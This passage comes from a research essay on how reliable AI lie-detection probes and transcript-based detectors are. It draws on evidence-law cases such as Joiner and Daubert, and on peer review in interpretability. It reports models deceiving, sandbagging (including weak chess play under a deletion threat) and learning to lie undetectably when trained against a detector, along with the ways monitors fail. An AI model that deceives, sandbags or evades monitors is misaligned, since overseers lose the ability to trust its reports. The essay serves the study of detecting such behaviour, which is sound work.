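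A model's false statement has several possible explanations. It may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably doing something similar. The statement may also be role-play, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

To illustrate the last of these, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. A common way of labelling lies would count this as one, because Gemini gives its real name when not told otherwise. But the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Simple obedience doesn't explain this well, since the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and Gemini readily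 dropped more far-fetched roles when asked. The researchers concluded that the prompt had apparently changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a perfect lie detector would not flag the claim, and the test would count that as an error.

A model that never drops a false claim may just be a good liar. This is hard to rule out because questioning, the usual way to find out what a model believes, is least reliable when the model is keeping up a lie.

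One workaround is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. These examples are easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

### Probes that work on one kind of lie

*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, takes this approach. It takes a model's belief to be whatever the model consistently says when nothing is pushing it to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest responses across seven datasets, all produced by the four open-weight models under test. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

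On the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing elsewhere that it knows. One probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. High scores can also mislead, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A program that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916 without any access to the model's internals.

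Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest answers that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They built a detector from the difference between a model's activations on questions it can answer and on questions nobody can. It separated the lies from the honest answers on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This is a small success on a hard test, because the detector could not rely on differences in wording. But when they set thresholds to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested caught half the lies on any model.

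A single probe may be the wrong thing to look for. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on the model Gemma 2 9B. Each probe used a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, placed before the same factual statements. The choice of instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance, while the layer and the training facts accounted for very little. Across ten deception datasets, the probe trained with the standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the one trained with the best all-round pair had 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

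That last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the probes. To check whether the choice was stable, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. So a developer who knows which kind of lie to expect can do somewhat better by choosing a probe for it, but that isn't possible when the aim is to rule out unknown kinds of deception.

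In one of the failures, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The model had given the answer despite instructions to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

### Eight probes and a flat-earther

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested this suspicion more directly. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half came from the models acting as ordinary assistants, and half from the same models playing one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The role's beliefs conflicted with the facts on every question. Most of the eight existing probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well.

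But every false answer came with a role in the prompt and every true answer came without one, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed that clue by placing both answers after the same role prompt. In a separate test of obedience, they asked for a sum in square brackets and compared a right answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

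| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired truthful and deceptive replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with examples where obeying means answering wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

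Two of these existing probes fell below chance once the prompts matched. The other two still worked, but they failed the obedience test almost completely, rating the wrong answer as more truthful because it followed instructions.

The study's labels are debatable. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so a model playing a flat-earther on request counts as lying. But a probe that flags a true statement as a lie because it is out of character is mistaken under any definition of lying.

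The new probe is the most encouraging result here. The researchers built its training data to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, but they did not train it on the roles. Someone else still needs to test it, because a probe that passes tests for known shortcuts can still rely on unknown ones. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role prompt.

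*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) also found that part of the problem can be fixed. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play in an 8-billion-parameter model. A language model then read descriptions of the main patterns in the activations and picked those likely to matter in other settings. Using only those patterns raised the AUROC on lies about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing patterns with the help of labels from the sandbagging data raised it to 0.832, so the activations did contain information useful for detecting sandbagging, but the role-play lies were not enough to locate it.

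### Detectors that read the transcript

Detectors other than probes also have this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to answer whether they had lied. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model chose a worse move after its prompt said it would be deleted if its rating rose too high.

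The researchers labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said without pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information, and about a quarter of them changed. In one setting, where the model judged its own earlier answers, 46 percent were unstable. The researchers checked GPT-5 against a human on at most ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60 to 100 percent. Because the labels are so uncertain, small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

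Fine-tuning raised the Gemma 3 detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on. On other kinds, they scored 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, but one trained on examples of a model denying that it had an ability did recognise deliberately weak chess, which looks like a similar kind of excuse.

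A large model, Qwen3-235B, did much better without training, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models were also better at judging a transcript presented as somebody else's than at answering whether they themselves had lied. The result is promising, but some of the lies came from models explicitly instructed to lie, and a reader who can see those instructions can easily catch the lies.

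A lie-detection contest in July 2026 gives some idea of how much examining a model's internals adds to reading its transcript. EleutherAI, a research group that led the contest for most of the month, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the public validation data by having a small model check the suspect model's claims against its own knowledge. Adding the suspect model's judgment of its own transcript, and in some cases a probe, raised this to 0.945. All five linear probes the group tested ranked lies and honest answers in the wrong order on at least one new dataset.

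The group doubts that its method detects lies, since it mostly catches false claims. The method would presumably struggle when the model being tested knows more than the checker or misleads by leaving things out, which is when a good probe would be most useful.

### Models trained to lie

The most careful attempt to establish what a model believes is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a secret may have learned to repeat the denial without believing it to be false.

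The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that reason in text before they answer. Some of these models treat the user as a woman and write this in their reasoning, but when asked, they answer that they don't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. As a further check, they gave the models tasks unlike those in training, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The better of the two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78 percent of such cases.

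The table compares lies that researchers prompted models to tell with lies that they trained models to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
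| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations was almost useless for these models. An error rate measured in one setting can therefore be wrong in another, even when the probe still partly distinguishes lies from honest answers.

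The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on models that only had instructions to keep the same secret, so training seems to have caused the drop in its score. The other two detectors also failed on those models, so this kind of lie was enough to defeat them even without training. A language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

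Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their test, since researchers must already have some way of detecting a lie to show that a model believes something other than what it says. The test therefore can't include lies that nobody knows how to verify, which may be the hardest to catch. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although the detectors may still be useful alongside other audits.

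Cooney and colleagues also re-examined the best-known result in the field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe detected at least 96 percent of prompted lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

### Training against the detector

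Ganis's volunteers had to learn their countermeasures. A model may learn some by accident if its developer uses a lie detector during training.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. A probe flagged suspected lies for simulated raters, who ranked undetected lies highest, then the truth, then detected lies. A model trained on their preferences could do well by being honest, but even better by lying without being detected.

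In some conditions, more than 85 percent of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the detector missed nearly all of them. In others, the model became mostly honest. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a high share of lies, when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, and when the model learned from fixed examples instead of trying out its own answers. With fixed examples, deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The models were small and the setting was simplified, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

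The experiments also show why an error rate measured before such training no longer applies. Suppose a detector catches 90 of a model's 100 lies. Training might stop the model from telling those 90, or it might teach the model to tell all 100 in a form the detector misses. The detector would flag nothing in either case, so we can't tell from low scores alone whether the model now tells ten lies or 100.

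Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping separate monitoring out of training for this reason. A developer that offers probe scores as evidence should therefore disclose whether the probe influenced training. Staff who keep adjusting the training until the scores look good presumably apply a weaker form of the same pressure.

### What a field trial of a probe would need

In most practical respects, AI researchers are much better placed than Kozel or Laken were. They can run thousands of conversations instead of scanning a few dozen volunteers, although thousands of answers from one model are evidence only about that model. They can restore a model to the same state and change one sentence of the prompt. The model does not get tired or remember the previous test. Researchers can also copy it and train one copy to lie, which nobody could do with a person, and they can let an opponent train another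 copy to defeat the probe.

The fMRI researchers had a large advantage because they could take for granted that a volunteer who had stolen a disc knew it and had a stable belief about it.

A field trial of a probe could draw its cases from ordinary use of the model, with the probe, layer and threshold fixed beforehand. Reviewers who had not seen the probe's scores would compare what the model reported with the record of what it did. If the model had read an error message and then told the user that everything worked, the record would show that the statement was false and that the model had access to the truth. This would be good evidence of a lie, but the reviewers would still need to rule out carelessness, perhaps by rerunning the case with the error message made impossible to overlook.

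The reviewers would have to examine a random sample of the runs that the probe passed as well as those it flagged. Otherwise they would count its false alarms but not the deceptive runs it missed. If one run in a thousand is deceptive, they would have to review about 100,000 random runs to find 100 deceptive ones. They could reduce this work by reviewing a larger share of the suspicious runs and adjusting the totals to account for that, provided that something other than the probe helped to choose those runs.

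Records of ordinary use would still miss lies that leave no trace. For those, the trial would need model organisms built by a separate team, some of them trained to evade the probe. Each should have an honest counterpart with similar training, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising that someone has altered the model. The people running the probe should not know which models are honest. They should also run a good transcript reader on the same cases, to see whether the probe catches anything the reader misses.

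A trial could measure the error rate on deception that records can verify and on evasions that a determined opponent can devise. It would not cover every lie a future model might tell, just as a clinical trial of fMRI lie detection could not reproduce the fear of prison. The developer would have to repeat at least part of the trial after retraining the model, because the new model may lie differently.

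## Does a finding in one model support a conclusion about another?

Researchers often can't study a deception probe on the model that someone needs to judge. Leading developers usually keep their weights secret, so most published results come from small open models, earlier versions or model organisms. Anyone who applies such a result to a different model is extrapolating. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) is the leading case on how far an expert may extrapolate.

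### The electrician and the infant mice

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. He often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid inside the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. In 1991 doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, and he claimed that the PCBs had "promoted" a cancer that would otherwise not have developed for many years, if at all.

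Joiner's experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had developed cancer after researchers injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdominal cavities. Joiner was an adult with a far smaller exposure, and he had a different type of cancer. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one of the experts admitted that none had found it in any other species.

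The experts also cited four studies of people. At an Italian capacitor factory, lung cancer deaths were higher than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to exposure at the plant. At a Monsanto factory that made PCBs, the increase was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study found a significant increase, but the workers had been exposed to mineral oil and the study didn't mention PCBs. A Japanese study also found a significant increase, but its subjects had consumed toxic rice oil and been exposed to many other possible carcinogens.

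The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court held that she had not abused her discretion. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from existing data, but wrote that a judge need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert" ("ipse dixit" is Latin for "he himself said it"). A judge may conclude that there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and ...".

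Joiner argued as if the question were whether animal studies can ever support an opinion about people. Rehnquist replied that the question was whether these studies supported this opinion, and that Joiner had never explained how they did. A developer would make the same mistake by arguing that research on small models is valuable in general. She has to explain why the differences between the models don't matter for her particular conclusion.

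Justice Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but objected that the trial judge had examined them one by one. The experts had never said that any single study was enough. They had weighed all the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks and as the defendants' own experts had done. The majority called the studies insufficient "individually or in combination", but explained only what was wrong with each one.

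In *Warrant, Causation, and the Atomism of Evidence Law* (2008), Susan Haack argued more generally that pieces of evidence too weak to justify a causal conclusion individually may justify it together, so screening each one separately can make it harder to reach the best-supported conclusion. *Atomism, Holism, and the Judicial Assessment of Evidence* argues that there is no simple answer to whether judges should assess evidence item by item or as a whole, partly because the choice also affects their power relative to lawyers and juries.

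To illustrate Haack's point with invented numbers, suppose a claim starts with a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 33 percent. Three such studies multiply the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Together they pass the "more likely than not" threshold, though none would alone. But this calculation assumes that the studies err independently. If ten studies all test small models that a system prompt has told to lie, they share the same weakness, and together they may provide little more evidence about a large model that lies unprompted than one of them would.

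### From small models to large ones

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have very similar architectures but range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

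Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the next two, and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the mean rose to 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Kumar concluded that the decline with model size came entirely from the narrow training data.

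The decline did disappear, but varied training can explain only a small part of the recovery. Without any style training, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe averaged 0.921 on the four new styles in the second experiment, compared with 0.485 in the first. Kumar attributes this difference to reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. Style training added only about 0.06. So the apparent effect of scale depended heavily on how the researcher built the probe, and it would have been a poor basis for predictions about larger models.

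Another result in the study did change with model size. A probe trained on role-play lies had an AUROC of 0.854 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only 0.222 in the 27-billion one. Someone who had tested only the smaller model might have expected the probe to be a fairly general lie detector. Kumar also cites a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with probes near chance on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and reaching 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion. We therefore can't assume that large models are either harder or easier to read than small ones.

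Between 29 and 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples behind all the Gemma figures may contain no lie, because the model gave the right answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these examples just as high as the real lies, so the probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie.

### From one version to the next

A developer may validate a probe on one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and release another. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this by training probes on two small models, updating the models, and reusing the probes unchanged. The probes covered four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, but not deception.

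Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, had little effect on the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases, compared with 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still contained the information, but the old probes no longer detected it well.

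Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, had more success with probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos took probes from four base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and applied each one to two successors of its base model. On the main test, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on the part of h that lies along w, so changes perpendicular to w don't affect it. Measuring the angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe. The two studies used different models, updates and prompts, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains their disagreement.

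A probe can fail after a model update even if its AUROC stays stable. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless cases cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied 16 public model updates, using probes for harmful requests with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. In 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. It reached 15.1 percent in the worst case, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

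Suppose the same thing happened to the deception probe in the earlier example, which catches 95 percent of lies in a setting where one answer in a hundred is deceptive. The share of flagged answers that are deceptive would fall from 49 percent to 6 percent. Shire and Kim found that they could repair the false alarms by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe now catches. For a deception probe, measuring the catch rate would require known lies from the new version.

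An update can also change how a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with the assistants that developers had made from them by post-training. In every model, probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. On another task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. If a causal intervention shows that one checkpoint uses a direction to lie, researchers should therefore repeat the intervention on the next checkpoint.

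SAE features raise similar problems. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 percent of the chat version's ability to predict text, nearly as much as one trained on the chat version. For an early Gemma model, the base SAE worked poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base features remained relevant in chat models but were active in different patterns, which they call feature drift. A label based on the passages that activate a feature in the base model may therefore not fit that feature in the chat model.

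### From model organisms to ordinary models

Researchers know when a model organism gives a false answer on purpose, or at least in response to a cue, because they trained it to do so. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for an effect that would carry over to models without such training. The study began with GPT-2 models that answered wrongly when a trigger word appeared and correctly otherwise. A control model had learned only the wrong answers.

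Nyoma arranged the activations at one layer in a table, with a row for each token, and calculated how much of it the eight strongest patterns leave out:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern. Averaged over layers, the residual rank of the triggered lies was 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the control model's identical wrong answers. Nyoma attributes this to the lying model also representing the truth, which adds competing patterns to its activations.

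The measure was also higher for lies in three models that Nyoma had not fine-tuned. When these models lied in a role-play, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as when they answered honestly. In a bluffing game, two of them invented their own lies, and the measure separated every lie from the matching true answer. This is some evidence that the finding transfers between models, but the game's instructions told the models to mislead someone. Without such instructions, one model gave in to social pressure on only one of 27 facts, so there were hardly any spontaneous lies to compare. On the smallest of the three models, the measure was also raised for honest mistakes.

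Many existing model organisms may resemble the control model more than the lying model, as the UK AI Security Institute's survey suggested. A detector could fail on one of these organisms and still catch ordinary lies.

Building an organism also usually involves fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning damaged many of Duan's probes even though it wasn't meant to train deception. When a probe fails on an organism, researchers need to know whether the lies or the fine-tuning caused the failure. A useful check in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) is to fit probes for a model's beliefs before modifying it, then score the same probes on each organism.

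### From one model family to another

The hope that findings will transfer between model families rests on universality, the idea that separately trained models learn many of the same features. Even if they do, a researcher can't simply copy a probe from one family to another, because the activations may have different lengths, and the 500th number in one has no particular connection with the 500th in the other.

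Nyoma addressed this with relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a fixed set of reference inputs. If both models process the same reference inputs, their lists of similarities can be compared entry by entry. A deception probe trained on one model family then detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.933, or 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed.

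These figures are impressive for a probe that wasn't trained on the other families, but *Rift* is a single-author preprint about small models and simple facts. Nyoma also found that adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth. The families may share a pattern that accompanies lying but doesn't cause it.

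Tsatsos cites a less encouraging result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). Directions that detected sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only after a trigger, worked for different hidden goals on the same base model but didn't transfer to other base models. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a direction that fails when copied to another model might still work after translation.

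### When one model reads another's text

In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues probed GLM-4.7-Flash while it read transcripts of runs by Gemini models. Whether this leaves an analytical gap depends on the conclusion. GLM's activations can directly support the claim that a transcript contains a false report, much as a human reader's judgment would. The gap is very wide if the claim is that Gemini meant to deceive, because GLM did not take the actions in the transcript and may represent only how the text looks to a reader.

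The probes may also have partly learned how Gemini writes about deception, because Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which runs were deceptive and wrote synthetic dialogues for training the probes, and the test runs came from Gemini models. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and present the probes as a complement to other evidence. The approach does have an advantage, since an outside critic can use it on a secret model if she has the transcripts.

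### Evidence that would narrow each gap

| Extrapolation | Bridging evidence |
|---|---|
| Small model to frontier model | The same procedure on several sizes, with a rule for choosing the layer fixed in advance and a prediction for the next size recorded before anyone tests it |
| One checkpoint to the next | Stored honest cases and fresh, independently verified lies run through the new version, a reset threshold, and repeated interventions |
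| Model organism to ordinary model | An honest model with similar fine-tuning, and lies from ordinary use that records can verify |
| One family to another | A test on a family that played no part in developing the method, with error rates at a fixed threshold |
| One model reading another's text | An open model's own activations compared with a reader's activations on the same transcripts |

A developer can run most of these tests on its own models. A prediction made in advance would be especially persuasive evidence that a finding extends to frontier-size models, because a researcher who already knows the answer can keep adjusting the layer or the training data until the trend looks right. Shire and Kim registered many of their predictions before scoring the second batch of updates, and they also reported the ones that failed.

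Several tests together could support a conclusion about another model even if none is sufficient alone. Tests on a series of model sizes, a carefully built model organism and a set of verified lies from ordinary use have different weaknesses. If their results agreed, a developer could make the kind of combined argument that Stevens thought Joiner's experts should have been allowed to make.

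## What counts as peer review for interpretability research?

Under Daubert, publication in a peer-reviewed journal is relevant but doesn't settle whether a method is reliable. The Supreme Court valued peer review because scrutiny by other scientists makes it more likely "that substantive flaws in methodology will be detected". It also accepted that good work may go unpublished because it is too recent or interests too few people. A gatekeeper should therefore give more weight to who has looked for flaws in a finding than to where it was published.

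Peer review in the narrow sense means that a journal or conference asks a few specialists to referee a manuscript before publishing it. In the broad sense, it covers all the checking that other researchers do, including after publication. Interpretability researchers do a lot of this broader checking, often on forums and social media.

### Research done for the case

When the Bendectin case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court looked first at whether the experts had done their research independently of the litigation, and second at peer review. None of the experts claimed to have studied whether Bendectin caused limb defects before lawyers hired them for this or related cases. In the court's opinion, printed in Environmental Law Reporter as *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), Judge Alex Kozinski gave three reasons why independence mattered. A scientist who has already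 reported her findings can't easily tailor them to a client, independent research usually has to satisfy funders and institutions, and so few scientists work on any one question that a party can't shop around for a convenient answer.

A proponent without independent research needs other objective evidence. The main kind is peer review, by which Kozinski meant publication in a recognised journal with genuine refereeing. In more than a decade of litigation, the plaintiffs' experts had published nothing on Bendectin in a scientific journal, though they had published plenty on other subjects. Kozinski wrote that it was as if scientists tacitly understood that "what's going on here is not science at all, but litigation". He also suspected that referees would have caught some glaring arithmetical errors in testimony from other Bendectin cases.

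The lack of publication did not decide the whole case. Kozinski left open a third route, in which experts explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and cite an objective source, such as a treatise, to show that at least a recognised minority of their field works that way. He would have been inclined to give most of the experts another chance to do this, but the court excluded them because none claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects, which the plaintiffs had to prove under California law.

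Developers often do interpretability research to inform a particular release, which looks a bit like research done for a lawsuit. But Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, which may be used mainly in court. Deception probes could qualify for a similar exception, since researchers build them to help people decide whether to trust a model. His point about tailoring still applies, but a developer that publishes its probe, layer and threshold before it trains a model can't have chosen them to make that model look good.

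Semrau shows that starting research before the case isn't enough. Laken's research began years earlier, so it would probably have passed Kozinski's test. But, as the prosecution noted, most of the support for the method came from Laken himself, who stood to profit from it. In a footnote, Kozinski asked, but did not answer, what a judge should infer when only a party's own experts have tested a method. For brain scans, Langleben and Moriarty (2012) proposed a publicly funded, peer-reviewed research programme with trials at several centres, partly because of the special interests involved. The closest equivalent for a probe would be a test by researchers whom the developer neither employs nor pays.

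### Where interpretability findings appear

| Place | Checks before publication | Scrutiny afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and refereed conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML | A few specialists read the manuscript, usually without running the code | Later papers and replications |
| arXiv, an open repository of preprints | Moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on topic, but nobody referees it | Whatever readers choose to do; authors can post corrected versions |
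| Transformer Circuits, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research | Colleagues, and for some papers outside researchers whom the authors invite to comment | Discussion on other sites, and replications on open models |
| Developers' blogs and system cards | Whatever the developer requires internally | Outside commentary, usually without access to the model |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites | Moderation, but no refereeing | Public comments and votes |

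These categories overlap, because a finding may begin as a forum post, become a preprint and reach a conference a year later.

Peer review is also under strain. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that NeurIPS submissions rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. They also report that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run an author's code and so judge the written account of the experiment.

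Two papers can pass peer review and still contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two conference papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network learns group operations, a generalised kind of arithmetic. A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly right but that their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare. A referee who read only one of the first two papers would have had little chance of discovering this.

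### Criticism and spread outside the journals

Informal criticism has changed how much a well-known result appears to explain. The result, published at a refereed conference, was a circuit of 26 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something, the task from Mahale's study. The paper included a measure of how faithfully the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. Lan and colleagues describe a LessWrong comment in which a researcher tested the circuit again with causal scrubbing, which involves swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter, then checking whether the model behaves the same way. The circuit recovered only fractions of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The commenter was unsure how to interpret these numbers, so the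 test didn't refute the circuit, but its results were less favourable than the paper's measure.

In another discussion, on the social network X, Heap and colleagues defended the claims in their study of SAEs trained on random networks and cleared up misunderstandings. Another researcher wrote that the experiment "has been done at least 3 times". The study first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and was later retitled to make the more modest claim that automatic metrics don't distinguish trained networks from random ones. Lan and colleagues don't discuss whether the exchange prompted the change.

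Unreviewed findings can also gain authority as they spread. In 2023 a team at an interpretability hackathon, a short research contest, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "he" and "she", and described the circuit as "preliminary" in the title of their entry. Three years later, Bai and colleagues included it among ten "well-established benchmarks", each with a "documented" ground-truth circuit. Others on the list came from an Alignment Forum post, a set of teaching materials and a Transformer Circuits paper. These findings may all be right, and other researchers have studied some of them closely. But someone who first saw the pronoun circuit as a benchmark would not know that its discoverers had called it preliminary.

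### Rerunning the code

Bai and colleagues built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, to do review work that human referees seldom have time for. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten by trying to replicate known results and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers' published projects.

The agent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and works through a pass-or-fail checklist. It checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, runs the code, and has a fresh session repeat the experiment without seeing the original report. It also tests the findings on a new model or new data. The researchers ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Three human judges used the same checklist, one for each project.

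| | Agents replicating known results | Agents on open questions | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failed on statistical significance | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for the human judge | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Overall, 80 percent of projects failed on statistical significance. To pass, a project had to report error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for its main results and explain what variation they measured. A project that failed may still have reached the right conclusion, but readers couldn't tell how much of the result might be noise. Four of the ten human projects made this basic omission.

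Some of the other failures were worse. One AI agent claimed that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Another calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the figure rose from 0.66 to 0.72 when MechEvalAgent used them all. A paper by human researchers on erasing concepts from a model reported results from probes and adversarial tests, but the code for both was missing.

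The agreement figures are less impressive than they look. Projects passed about three-quarters of the items on average, and two judges who each passed three-quarters of items at random would agree on

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

or about 62 percent of them. The human judges were also among the researchers who wrote the paper. Still, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the humans found and reported another 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, or showed it only the written report, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average, partly because it then failed too many items. So running the code apparently made a real difference.

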